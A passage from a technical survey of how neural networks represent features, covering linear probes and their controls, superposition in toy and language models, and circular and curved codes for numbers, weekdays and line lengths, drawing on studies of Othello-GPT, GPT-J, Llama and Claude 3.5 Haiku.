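Some relations below the threshold were also linear. A model can also answer questions about a relation correctly without a linear map for it. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the relation's causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average. The model may store such facts one by one rather than use a rule for the whole relation, though Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model retrieves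 them.

Linearity scores contain information about frequency that the model's confidence doesn't. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Given the linearity scores, it estimated how often an object appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten 65% of the time. Given only the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to correct answers, the figure was 42%.

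The thresholds suggest that rare facts are less likely to be represented linearly. But they describe averages over whole relations, so they don't show that a rare fact within a common relation lacks a linear code. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linearity, because supporting that claim would require retraining models with altered frequencies. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as connecting things in a more regular pattern.

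The prediction also applies to facts a model has stored during training, whereas a fact about a new story may not appear in the training data. If a text introduces Ann and puts her in the cellar, the prediction probably depends on how often the model has had to track people and places in general. Othello-GPT's features are extremely common by comparison, since every square was "mine" or "theirs" in many millions of positions across its 20 million training games. Its near-perfect linearity may therefore be a poor guide to features that a language model uses only occasionally.

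### From a list of directions to a structured code

When a feature has a direction, that direction may be part of a larger pattern. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg built the 192 directions of Othello-GPT's linear probes from shared parts using a *tensor product representation*, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way to store structured information in neural networks.

The scheme gives each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each label a vector $f_c$. To record that a square has a certain label, one multiplies every entry of the square's vector by every entry of the label's vector, which produces a matrix. The sum of these matrices over all 64 squares is the *binding matrix*:

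$$B = \sum_{s} r_s\, f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

where $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$. If the square vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying $B$ by $r_s$ cancels all the other squares and leaves the label vector of square $s$. In general, the score for square $s$ having label $c$ is

$$r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

The probe computes $B$ from the residual stream with a learned linear map, so for fixed vectors $r_s$ and $f_c$, the score is still a weighted sum of the activations. Each pair of a square and a label therefore corresponds to an ordinary direction.

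With 52 numbers per square vector and two per label vector, this probe has only 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes (56,582 against $192 \times 512 = 98{,}304$). Much of the reduction comes from removing a redundant direction for each square, rather than from structure. A softmax over three labels depends only on the differences between their scores, so two directions per square are enough. Using two reduces the linear probes to $128 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ parameters without changing any answer. Sharing parts across squares removes only about 14% of the remaining parameters.

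High accuracy with fewer parameters isn't evidence of structure in the model. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg ran a control in which they replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones, giving each square–label pair its own random vector. The tensor product probe was 99% accurate on these too, although the vectors had no shared parts.

The arrangement of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the learned vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random vectors. The control used the same boards, so the difference must come from Othello-GPT's activations.

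Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also edited the board by replacing one square's label in the binding matrix and converting the change back into activations. The model's moves followed these edits about as well as they followed edits made with linear probes. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or uses separate codes for squares and labels. Their result shows that a set of directions can be one way to describe a more structured code, and that a linear probe won't reveal that structure.

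The distinction would matter more for a language model than for Othello, which has only 64 squares. A model with a separate direction for every combination of 1,000 people and 100 places would need 100,000 directions. A code that combines parts needs 1,100 vectors, one for each person and each place, and a way to bind them. It could also represent a person in a place where the model has never encountered that person.

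### What probes miss and what they overstate

Failed probes are ambiguous because the experimenter chooses the labels, as the black/white probes showed. A successful probe can mislead too. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from a known mathematical result about networks with random weights. Such a network computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input. A weighted sum of enough of these functions can approximate almost any smooth function, including one the network never learned to represent.

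Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrated this by scrambling two hidden numbers with a fixed nonlinear transformation and feeding the result to a small network. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, even though the network's weights were random. The probe was as accurate on this untrained network as on one trained to report the numbers.

The difference appeared when they reversed the probe and tried to predict the activations from the two numbers. They call the share of the activations' variance explained this way *reverse predictivity*. At a width of 1,024, it was about 20% for the random network. It was 99% for networks trained with a penalty on large weights and 78% for networks trained without one. Probes were perfectly accurate on both trained versions, so even in a trained network, a substantial part of the activity can reflect something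 other than the features a probe finds.

They then tested DINOv3, an image model from Meta, on drawings of people and animals with 12 known position coordinates. Linear probes explained 88% of the variation in these coordinates, but the coordinates explained only 18% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 2% for a model with random weights. No 12 features could have explained more than about 60%. The coordinates therefore explained much more than chance, but far less than they would if the activations mainly encoded position.

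A third test is whether a probe still works when the inputs change. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one style of drawing and tested them on another with the same underlying positions. The average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for a model with random weights, so the trained model kept its advantage when the style changed.

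Random features are a more serious problem for some properties than for others. In chess, where the board is a complicated function of the moves, Karvonen's probes were much less accurate on networks with random weights than on trained ones. But a probe might be able to read a simple property of a text from a random network, so probe studies of language models need the same control. Trained language models can also contain combinations of features that they have no obvious reason to compute, as Marks found for statements by "Alice" and "Bob". Comparing against a random network doesn't rule these out.

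Reverse predictivity is harder to apply to a language model. A model that represents thousands of features will give each one a small share of its variance, so a low score doesn't mean the feature is unimportant. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models and left language models to future work. They expect that steering with directions that fail their tests will work on familiar inputs but less well on new combinations. Nobody can conclude this from probe accuracy alone.

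Lee, Canby and colleagues also distinguish between whether a model forms a linear representation, which a probe can test, and whether it uses that representation, which takes an intervention to test. The single-layer Othello model of Hazineh and colleagues passed the first test, at least roughly, but failed the second.

Low scores are ambiguous as well. Reverse predictivity underrates features that are absent from most inputs, because they contribute little to the total variance. A linear probe can also fail on features that the model combines by addition when many features share the same dimensions.

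## How limited width divides directions among features

Othello-GPT can give every square its own directions because the board takes up at most 128 of the 512 dimensions in its residual stream. A language model trained on web text has to fit facts about people, places, grammar, code and much else into a few thousand dimensions. If it has more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, an arrangement called *superposition*. Superposition causes *interference*, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature with an overlapping direction.

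### Compressing sparse features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a very small network. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, which it compresses into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct:

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a higher $S$ means sparser features. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which stands for how much it would help a real model's predictions. Training minimises the weighted error

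$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the loss comes down to a balance between two costs:

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The sum on the left grows when the network leaves out important features, and the sum on the right grows when directions overlap. In a linear network, overlap always adds more loss than representing extra features removes, so the network uses its $m$ dimensions for the $m$ most important features and leaves out the rest.

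The ReLU changes the balance by removing negative interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is active, with value $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, which recovers the original values exactly. But if all three features are active with equal values, their contributions cancel and the hidden vector is the same as when none is active. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together.

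Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. As features become sparser, the network stores less important ones it had ignored, and the important ones no longer get a dimension to themselves. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, the most important features were the last to share dimensions.

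Two features in one dimension are enough to work out where sharing starts to pay. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, one has importance 1 and the other has a lower importance $I$. The network can store only the more important feature and always guess the average for the other, at a cost of $I\,p(1-p)$. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU recovers both unless they are active together, when they cancel and the network misses both, at a cost of $(1+I)\,p^2$. Sharing is cheaper when

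$$p < \frac{I}{1 + 2I}$$

| Importance of the lesser feature | Sharing is cheaper if each feature is active on fewer than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% of inputs |
| 0.1 | 8% of inputs |
| 0.01 | 1% of inputs |

A feature of little importance is thus represented only if the data is very sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of importances and sparsities for this case, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, having it share the dimension, and giving it the whole dimension.

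### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget that the network divides among its features. They define the *capacity* of a feature as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 if the network ignores it. Two features in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, and each feature in a regular pentagon has 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

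In the best allocation, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount however much capacity the feature already has, and it gets no capacity if the reduction would always be smaller.

Scherlis and colleagues solved for the allocation in a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer hidden units than features. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The solution depends on the features' *kurtosis* $k$, the average of $x_i^4$ when the average of $x_i^2$ is 1. Kurtosis is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. If $k$ is greater than 3, the capacity of a feature is

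$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities use up all the dimensions. Features with $v_i$ above $\lambda$ get a full dimension, and those below $2\lambda/(k-1)$ get none. If $k$ is 3 or less, no feature gets a fraction.

For a feature that is active with probability $p$, and equally often $+a$ or $-a$ when active, the kurtosis $k$ is $1/p$. If such features are active on a tenth of inputs, $k$ is 10, and a feature with half the importance needed for a full dimension gets 0.36 of a dimension. Features then share dimensions over a 4.5-fold range of importance. If they are active on one input in a thousand, the range is about 500-fold. A network trained on sparse data can therefore keep features that are much less important than those with their own dimensions.

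The contents of an Othello square fall on the other side of the threshold. If "mine" counts as $+1$, "theirs" as $-1$ and empty as 0, the kurtosis is about 1.9, since 53% of squares are occupied on average. For the distinction between empty and occupied, it is about 1. By this rule, each board feature should get a whole dimension or none. The rule is only a rough guide, because it assumes independent features and a much simpler network. But it suggests that Othello is a poor place to look for superposition, even apart from the model's spare dimensions.

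### How much features interfere

The board needs at most 128 directions. The four central squares are never empty, so each needs one direction instead of two, which reduces the total to 124. Lee and colleagues' structured probe needed only 104 dimensions (52 times two). Othello-GPT therefore has enough dimensions to encode the board without interference between squares.

For a model with more features than dimensions, random directions give a useful estimate. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $k$ other features are active, each with strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical interference is

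$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign and add up to $k/\sqrt{d}$. For 64 active features, the two estimates are far apart:

| Dimensions | Typical interference | If all overlaps add up | Chance that an inactive feature reads above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.003% |

The last column assumes that the interference follows a bell curve. An active feature reads about 1, so 0.5 is a natural cut-off. With a million inactive features, a model with 512 dimensions would have nearly 80,000 false alarms at a time, and one with 4,096 dimensions would have about 30. The total number of features affects the number of false alarms but not the size of the interference, which depends on how many features are active at once.

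The need to handle the worst case explains why theoretical results on superposition can seem to disagree. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that must accurately read every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$, which is about 4,096 for 64 active features, ignoring constants. A decoder that searches for the few active features that best explain the activations needs a width that grows only about as fast as $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. A neuron in a transformer can't run such a search, but it also doesn't need to handle every combination, because most never occur in text.

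Real features also don't point in random directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) found evidence, from a fairly small set of features with human ratings for comparison, that language models align related features instead of keeping them nearly perpendicular. Alignment can greatly increase interference. If ten active features each have a positive overlap of 0.2 with another feature, they add 2 to its reading, whereas ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically add about 0.05. But the extra signal may help if the features tend to occur together, because the presence of some is evidence for the others. Shi and colleagues report that toy models trained on correlated features use overlap in this way and arrange features in clusters and circles.

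### Whether the code becomes sparser, more partial or less linear

A language model has so little room for each feature that one might expect it to represent the world less completely than Othello-GPT does. Limited width gives no direct reason to expect its representations to be sparser or less linear as well.

How sparse a feature is, meaning how rarely it is active, depends mainly on the data. Each Othello square always has exactly one of three labels, so 64 of the 192 combinations of a square and a label are true at every move. By contrast, most facts about the world are irrelevant to most text. Elhage and colleagues give the example that most words don't refer to Martin Luther King. If a language model had a million features and 100 of them were active at a typical word, only 0.01% would be active, and unlimited width wouldn't change that. Superposition causes less interference when features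 are sparse, but limited width doesn't make them sparser. It doesn't make the activations sparse either, since each activation vector is a sum of many directions and normally has few zeros.

Limited width does lead a network to represent only some features, at least among those of low importance. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of nearly full length and others had directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks represented more features, until all of them were represented. At every width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

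Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing what a feature costs in each group. Leaving it out costs the same at any width, while including it causes interference, which falls as the network gets wider. The two costs are of similar size at a critical width of roughly

$$m^* \sim E\,\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ the average number active at once. The formula leaves out a constant factor. For their experiment it gives 265.

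Because $n$ appears only inside the logarithm, the total number of features affects the required width much less than the number active at once, $E$. Suppose a language model has ten million features. With 100 active at once, the formula gives a width of about 1,150, and with 1,000 active, about 9,200. A model with 4,096 dimensions would have room for all its features in the first case but not the second, so we need a good estimate of $E$ to use the formula to determine whether a model's features fit. The formula also assumes that features are independent.

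When some features were more frequent than others, the rarest were the last to get a direction, and frequent ones took up more of the available dimensions. This would be consistent with a language model tracking the main characters of a story but not the contents of every drawer. But limited width is only one possible cause of such gaps. A model may also leave out a fact because it never helps prediction, as with the irrelevant container names in Li, Cao and Cheung's planning task. A wider model would encode features that had been left out for lack of dimensions, but it would have no more reason to encode facts that don't help prediction.

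The number of features a toy model represents also depends on its training settings, even when the data and width stay the same. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks weights towards zero, in toy models with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Strong weight decay led the model to represent only about as many features as it had dimensions. When they reversed the rule, so that it pushed feature vectors towards a length of 1, the model represented nearly all 1,000 features.

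A model must also compute its features, which may take more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of yes/no functions. The number of these functions that a network of fixed depth can compute grows no faster than about $m^2/\log m$ with its width $m$, whereas the number of yes/no values it can store grows exponentially. World state often takes a lot of computation, since a model has to work out who owns a disc, or a car, from a series of events. A model could therefore reach the limit on how many features it can compute long before the limit on how many it can store.

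The code remains linear under superposition. The activation vector is still a weighted sum of the feature directions, even when they overlap, and adding more of $W_i$ still raises feature $i$. Reading a feature accurately takes a nonlinear step to filter out interference. Shi and colleagues use the term "non-linear superposition" for features that only a nonlinear decoder can recover, which is easy to misread as a claim about how the model stores them. Some small networks do use nonlinear codes when capacity is tight, for example by encoding different facts in a vector's magnitude, but those codes need an explanation other than superposition.

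The distinction affects how to interpret a low score from a linear probe. When two features are stored as $h = f_1 - f_2$, linear regression can't explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rarely they are active, while a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score doesn't show that a feature is absent. However, the limit applies to probes that predict a feature's value. A linear classifier that classifies $f_1$ as active whenever $h$ is above 0.5 is wrong only when both features are active, because its threshold already excludes the negative values that $f_2$ produces.

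Most Othello probes are classifiers of this kind, so interference probably doesn't explain why the black/white probes fail. They would fail even without it, because colour is the product of ownership and turn.

### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used its vector in the output layer as the feature's direction. With more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the vectors have to overlap. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, or number of dimensions.

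In their toy model, overlaps of this size lead to a specific scaling law. When the network represents all its features, squared interference is the main source of error, so the loss also falls as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. When it represents only the most frequent features, the loss depends on how common the missing ones are. Liu and colleagues fitted the language models' losses with

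$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on model size. They found $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models, a series that Google DeepMind trained to study scaling, gave $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

The agreement is suggestive, but both parts of it could have other explanations. Random vectors also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so the measured overlaps don't show that training arranged the tokens to limit interference. Wider language models are also usually deeper, so depth could account for some of the fall in loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from limited depth, and they have to assume that this part shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection between superposition and scaling but consider the mechanism unproven.

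The results also provide little evidence about how models represent world state. A language model must be able to output every token in its vocabulary, so training strongly favors giving each token a usable vector, but there is no similar pressure to encode where every object in a story is. A model could therefore have strong superposition among tokens in its output layer while its middle layers encode only a small fraction of the facts about world state.

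In an experiment that Guo and colleagues cite, Sarkar and Deka trained small models to imitate a larger language model, a procedure called distillation. Below a critical width, the small models' loss levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to features that the narrow models had dropped. According to Guo and colleagues, the critical width followed the same $E\log(n/E)$ pattern as in the toy model. The floor shows that something is missing, but identifying the missing features would require probing for particular facts at each width.

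Superposition may also affect the order in which a model learns its features. In a simplified model of training, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) found that random overlaps mix features, so they are learned at more similar rates. If this holds for language models, a feature's frequency may predict whether it gets a direction more reliably than it predicts when the model learns it.

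### Smaller Othello models

Othello would be a good test of these ideas, because experimenters know the full world state and can count the directions needed to represent it. Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, made legal moves about 95% of the time, and most of the larger ones exceeded 99%.

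Linear mine/theirs probes were about 91% accurate on the single-layer models, but Garg's baseline, which ignores flips, already reaches 81%. The probes therefore remove only about half of the baseline's errors.

Depth may explain why editing the encoded board had little effect on the single-layer model's moves. If Hazineh and colleagues edited the activations where they probed them, after the layer had finished, only the final map from activations to move scores remained. That map is essentially linear, but a legal move depends on a combination of an empty square, opposing discs and one of the player's own discs. A model can't apply such a rule to the board without another nonlinear layer. The same reasoning fits the eight-layer model, where edits in the last two layers also had almost no effect, even though the probes were most accurate there. The single-layer model must have found its legal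 moves some other way, perhaps from partial facts about the board that it computed within the layer.

These experiments varied depth and the number of heads but kept the width at 512, and no published study seems to vary Othello-GPT's width alone. Cao and colleagues analysed the same 512-dimensional model, and Karvonen's chess models were also 512 dimensions wide. The language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on Othello differ in width, but also in depth and architecture. The mixed-game models of Chawla and colleagues had to represent two games in 512 dimensions, and their probes were slightly less accurate than those on single-game models. But even with separate directions for each game, the two boards would need at most half of these dimensions.

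The toy models imply fairly clearly that an Othello-GPT with only 64 dimensions would drop some squares, or the distinction between "mine" and "theirs" on some of them, rather than encode the whole board with overlapping directions. At that width, the board's 124 directions could no longer all be orthogonal, and random directions would produce interference of $\sqrt{64/64} = 1$, as strong as the signal. Every square always has a value, so the model couldn't rely on most features being inactive. However, neighbouring discs often belong to the same player, so the model might save space by encoding groups of squares together.

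To test this, an experimenter would have to narrow the residual stream while keeping the 2,048 neurons in each MLP. Standard designs shrink both together, so a less accurate board representation could result from too few neurons to compute the board rather than too few dimensions to store it.

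## Circular, curved and simplex-shaped codes in small and large models

A model needs at most two directions to represent an Othello square, because the square can only be "mine", "theirs" or empty. Numbers, weekdays and probabilities take many values, some closer together than others, and small networks often arrange them in circles, triangles and other shapes. Researchers have since looked for several of these shapes in language models trained on web text.

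### Modular addition on circles

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Training used only 30% of the possible pairs, but the model eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

The trained model places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the coordinates

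$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention and MLP layers do this with the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and a similar one for the sine. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

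A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, for instance, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. But the model uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and the wrong one totals 1.4.

Sums of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the model's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

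Other small networks solve modular addition somewhat differently. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that simple MLPs use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, whereas one-layer transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings could also change the mechanism.

Multiplication seemed to need a much messier code than addition, with every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the model in coordinates that suit addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5 (2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7). Labelling each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition, and the transformer's code again consists of a few frequencies.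 As with black and white in Othello, the code had looked complicated because of the experimenters' choice of labels.

### A helix for ordinary addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar code in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave these language models sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got between 77% and 98% of them right. The researchers approximated the model's vector for a number $a$ by a linear map of

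$$\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\big] \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this code combines one line with four circles. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is even. For whole numbers, the period-2 "circle" is a single direction, because its sine is always zero. All four periods divide 100, so 5 and 105 have the same position on every circle and differ only in their position on the line.

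To test whether the models use this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum and replaced its vector for the first number with the helix approximation of another number. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose:

| Replacement vector | Largest rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
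| Leading principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

In GPT-J, attention heads copy both helices to the last token, MLPs in the middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small model, but they could not isolate this computation. They also cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which individual neurons implement many heuristics rather than one algorithm. The helix worked less well than principal components for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures.

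The small and large models therefore both represent numbers on circles, and probably both add them by adding angles, but they use different frequencies. Because 113 is prime, a circle of any frequency in the small model gives all 113 numbers different positions, so no frequency is special. The language models' periods follow the decimal system, although the researchers partly assumed the period of 100. The line also has no counterpart in the small model, where numbers wrap round and have no overall size.

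### Circles for weekdays and months

Weekdays and months repeat, so a circle is a natural format for them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. They used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped similar dictionary directions, and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In some plots, the days of the week or the months of the year appeared in order around a circle.

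The coordinates show in what sense a circle is linear. Suppose a model places the days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1:

| Day | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A linear readout with access to both dimensions can identify every day. For example, the weighted sum $0.62x + 0.78y$ is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the rest. Each of the other days has a similar sum that is highest for that day.

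No single dimension can keep the days in calendar order, because the value along any axis falls on one side of the circle and rises again on the other. On the $x$ axis, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, as do two other pairs of days. A slightly tilted axis separates all seven days but puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

A circle therefore contradicts the claim that every feature has a single direction, but not the claim that every feature can be read with a weighted sum. Engels and colleagues draw the same distinction in a footnote, calling their circles linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension. A circle's two coordinates also depend on each other, unlike two unrelated features. Since $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, knowing $x$ leaves only two possible values of $y$.

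Language models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They then moved a day or month to another position on the circle and set the rest of its vector to an average value. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector.

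A model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but correctly answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions. Mistral and Llama did very badly on plain addition modulo 7 without weekdays.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

The vectors for the seven days of the week can lie on a circle even if the positions between them mean nothing. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that these positions do have meaning. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" shifted the vector for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B, with further experiments on two other models.

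The researchers reproduced the shifts, but these were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects. When the researchers moved a weekday's representation halfway to the next day's along the circle, the hour that the model predicted for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the plane of the circle, which separated "early" from "late", shifted the prediction by one to two hours. So the model does encode the time of day, but not mainly as a position on the weekday circle.

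Steering gave a similar result. When Gupta and colleagues moved the representation steadily round the ring in layer 2, the model's output changed little near each weekday and rapidly between them. The change was much smoother when they steered in a late layer, but changes to a vector that close to the output carry over more directly into word probabilities. In natural text, they found seven clusters with little between them after subtracting the shift that the preceding context caused in all seven days alike.

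The circular arrangement is real, but these results suggest it works more like seven labels whose positions record which days are neighbours. Weekdays are an unusually favourable case for this conclusion because text names only seven of them, so the same tests on a continuous quantity such as colour could give different results. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculations.

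### A curve for character counts

Language models also seem to represent the number of characters in a line along a curve, even though this number doesn't repeat in a cycle. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to add up their lengths to calculate how much room is left.

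The model's average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe could still predict the count after the first layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because some weighted sum of these dimensions increases steadily along the curve. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model encodes the count along a straight line or uses only that sum.

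Curvature lets later layers pick out a particular count. If the model stored the count along a line, any weighted sum would only rise or fall as the count increased, so it couldn't peak at 42. On a suitable curve, the sum can peak there, as the sum for Tuesday does on the weekday circle. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would also allow this but would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues see the curve as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinguishable. This explanation connects the code's shape to the model's limited width, but the study did not test it by varying that width.

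The model also uses the curve to compute how much space is left on the line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the one for the line width, so that the two match best when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The model then stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Removing the curve's subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, and replacing the encoded count with another changed where the model broke the line.

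The exact shape of the curve may not matter much. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to break lines. The model's average error was 4.6 characters after training on the task and 7.3 after training to match an idealised helix. Yet over counts from 20 to 300, the task-trained model matched the helix hardly better than the original model did ($R^2$ of 0.19 and 0.18).

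### Storing values by magnitude

Circles and curves still allow linear readout from several dimensions, but in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that does not. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and carry information forward in a single state vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order.

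The smallest networks stored tokens from different positions along the same directions but at different sizes. A version with one dimension and two tokens shows how this works. Let each token be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the state be

$$h = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$$

The four possible sequences give states of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The sign of $h$ gives the first token. But the second token is $+1$ at 1.5 and −0.5, and $-1$ at 0.5 and −1.5, so no single threshold can identify it. To find it, one has to work out $x_1$ first, subtract it from $h$, and look at what is left.

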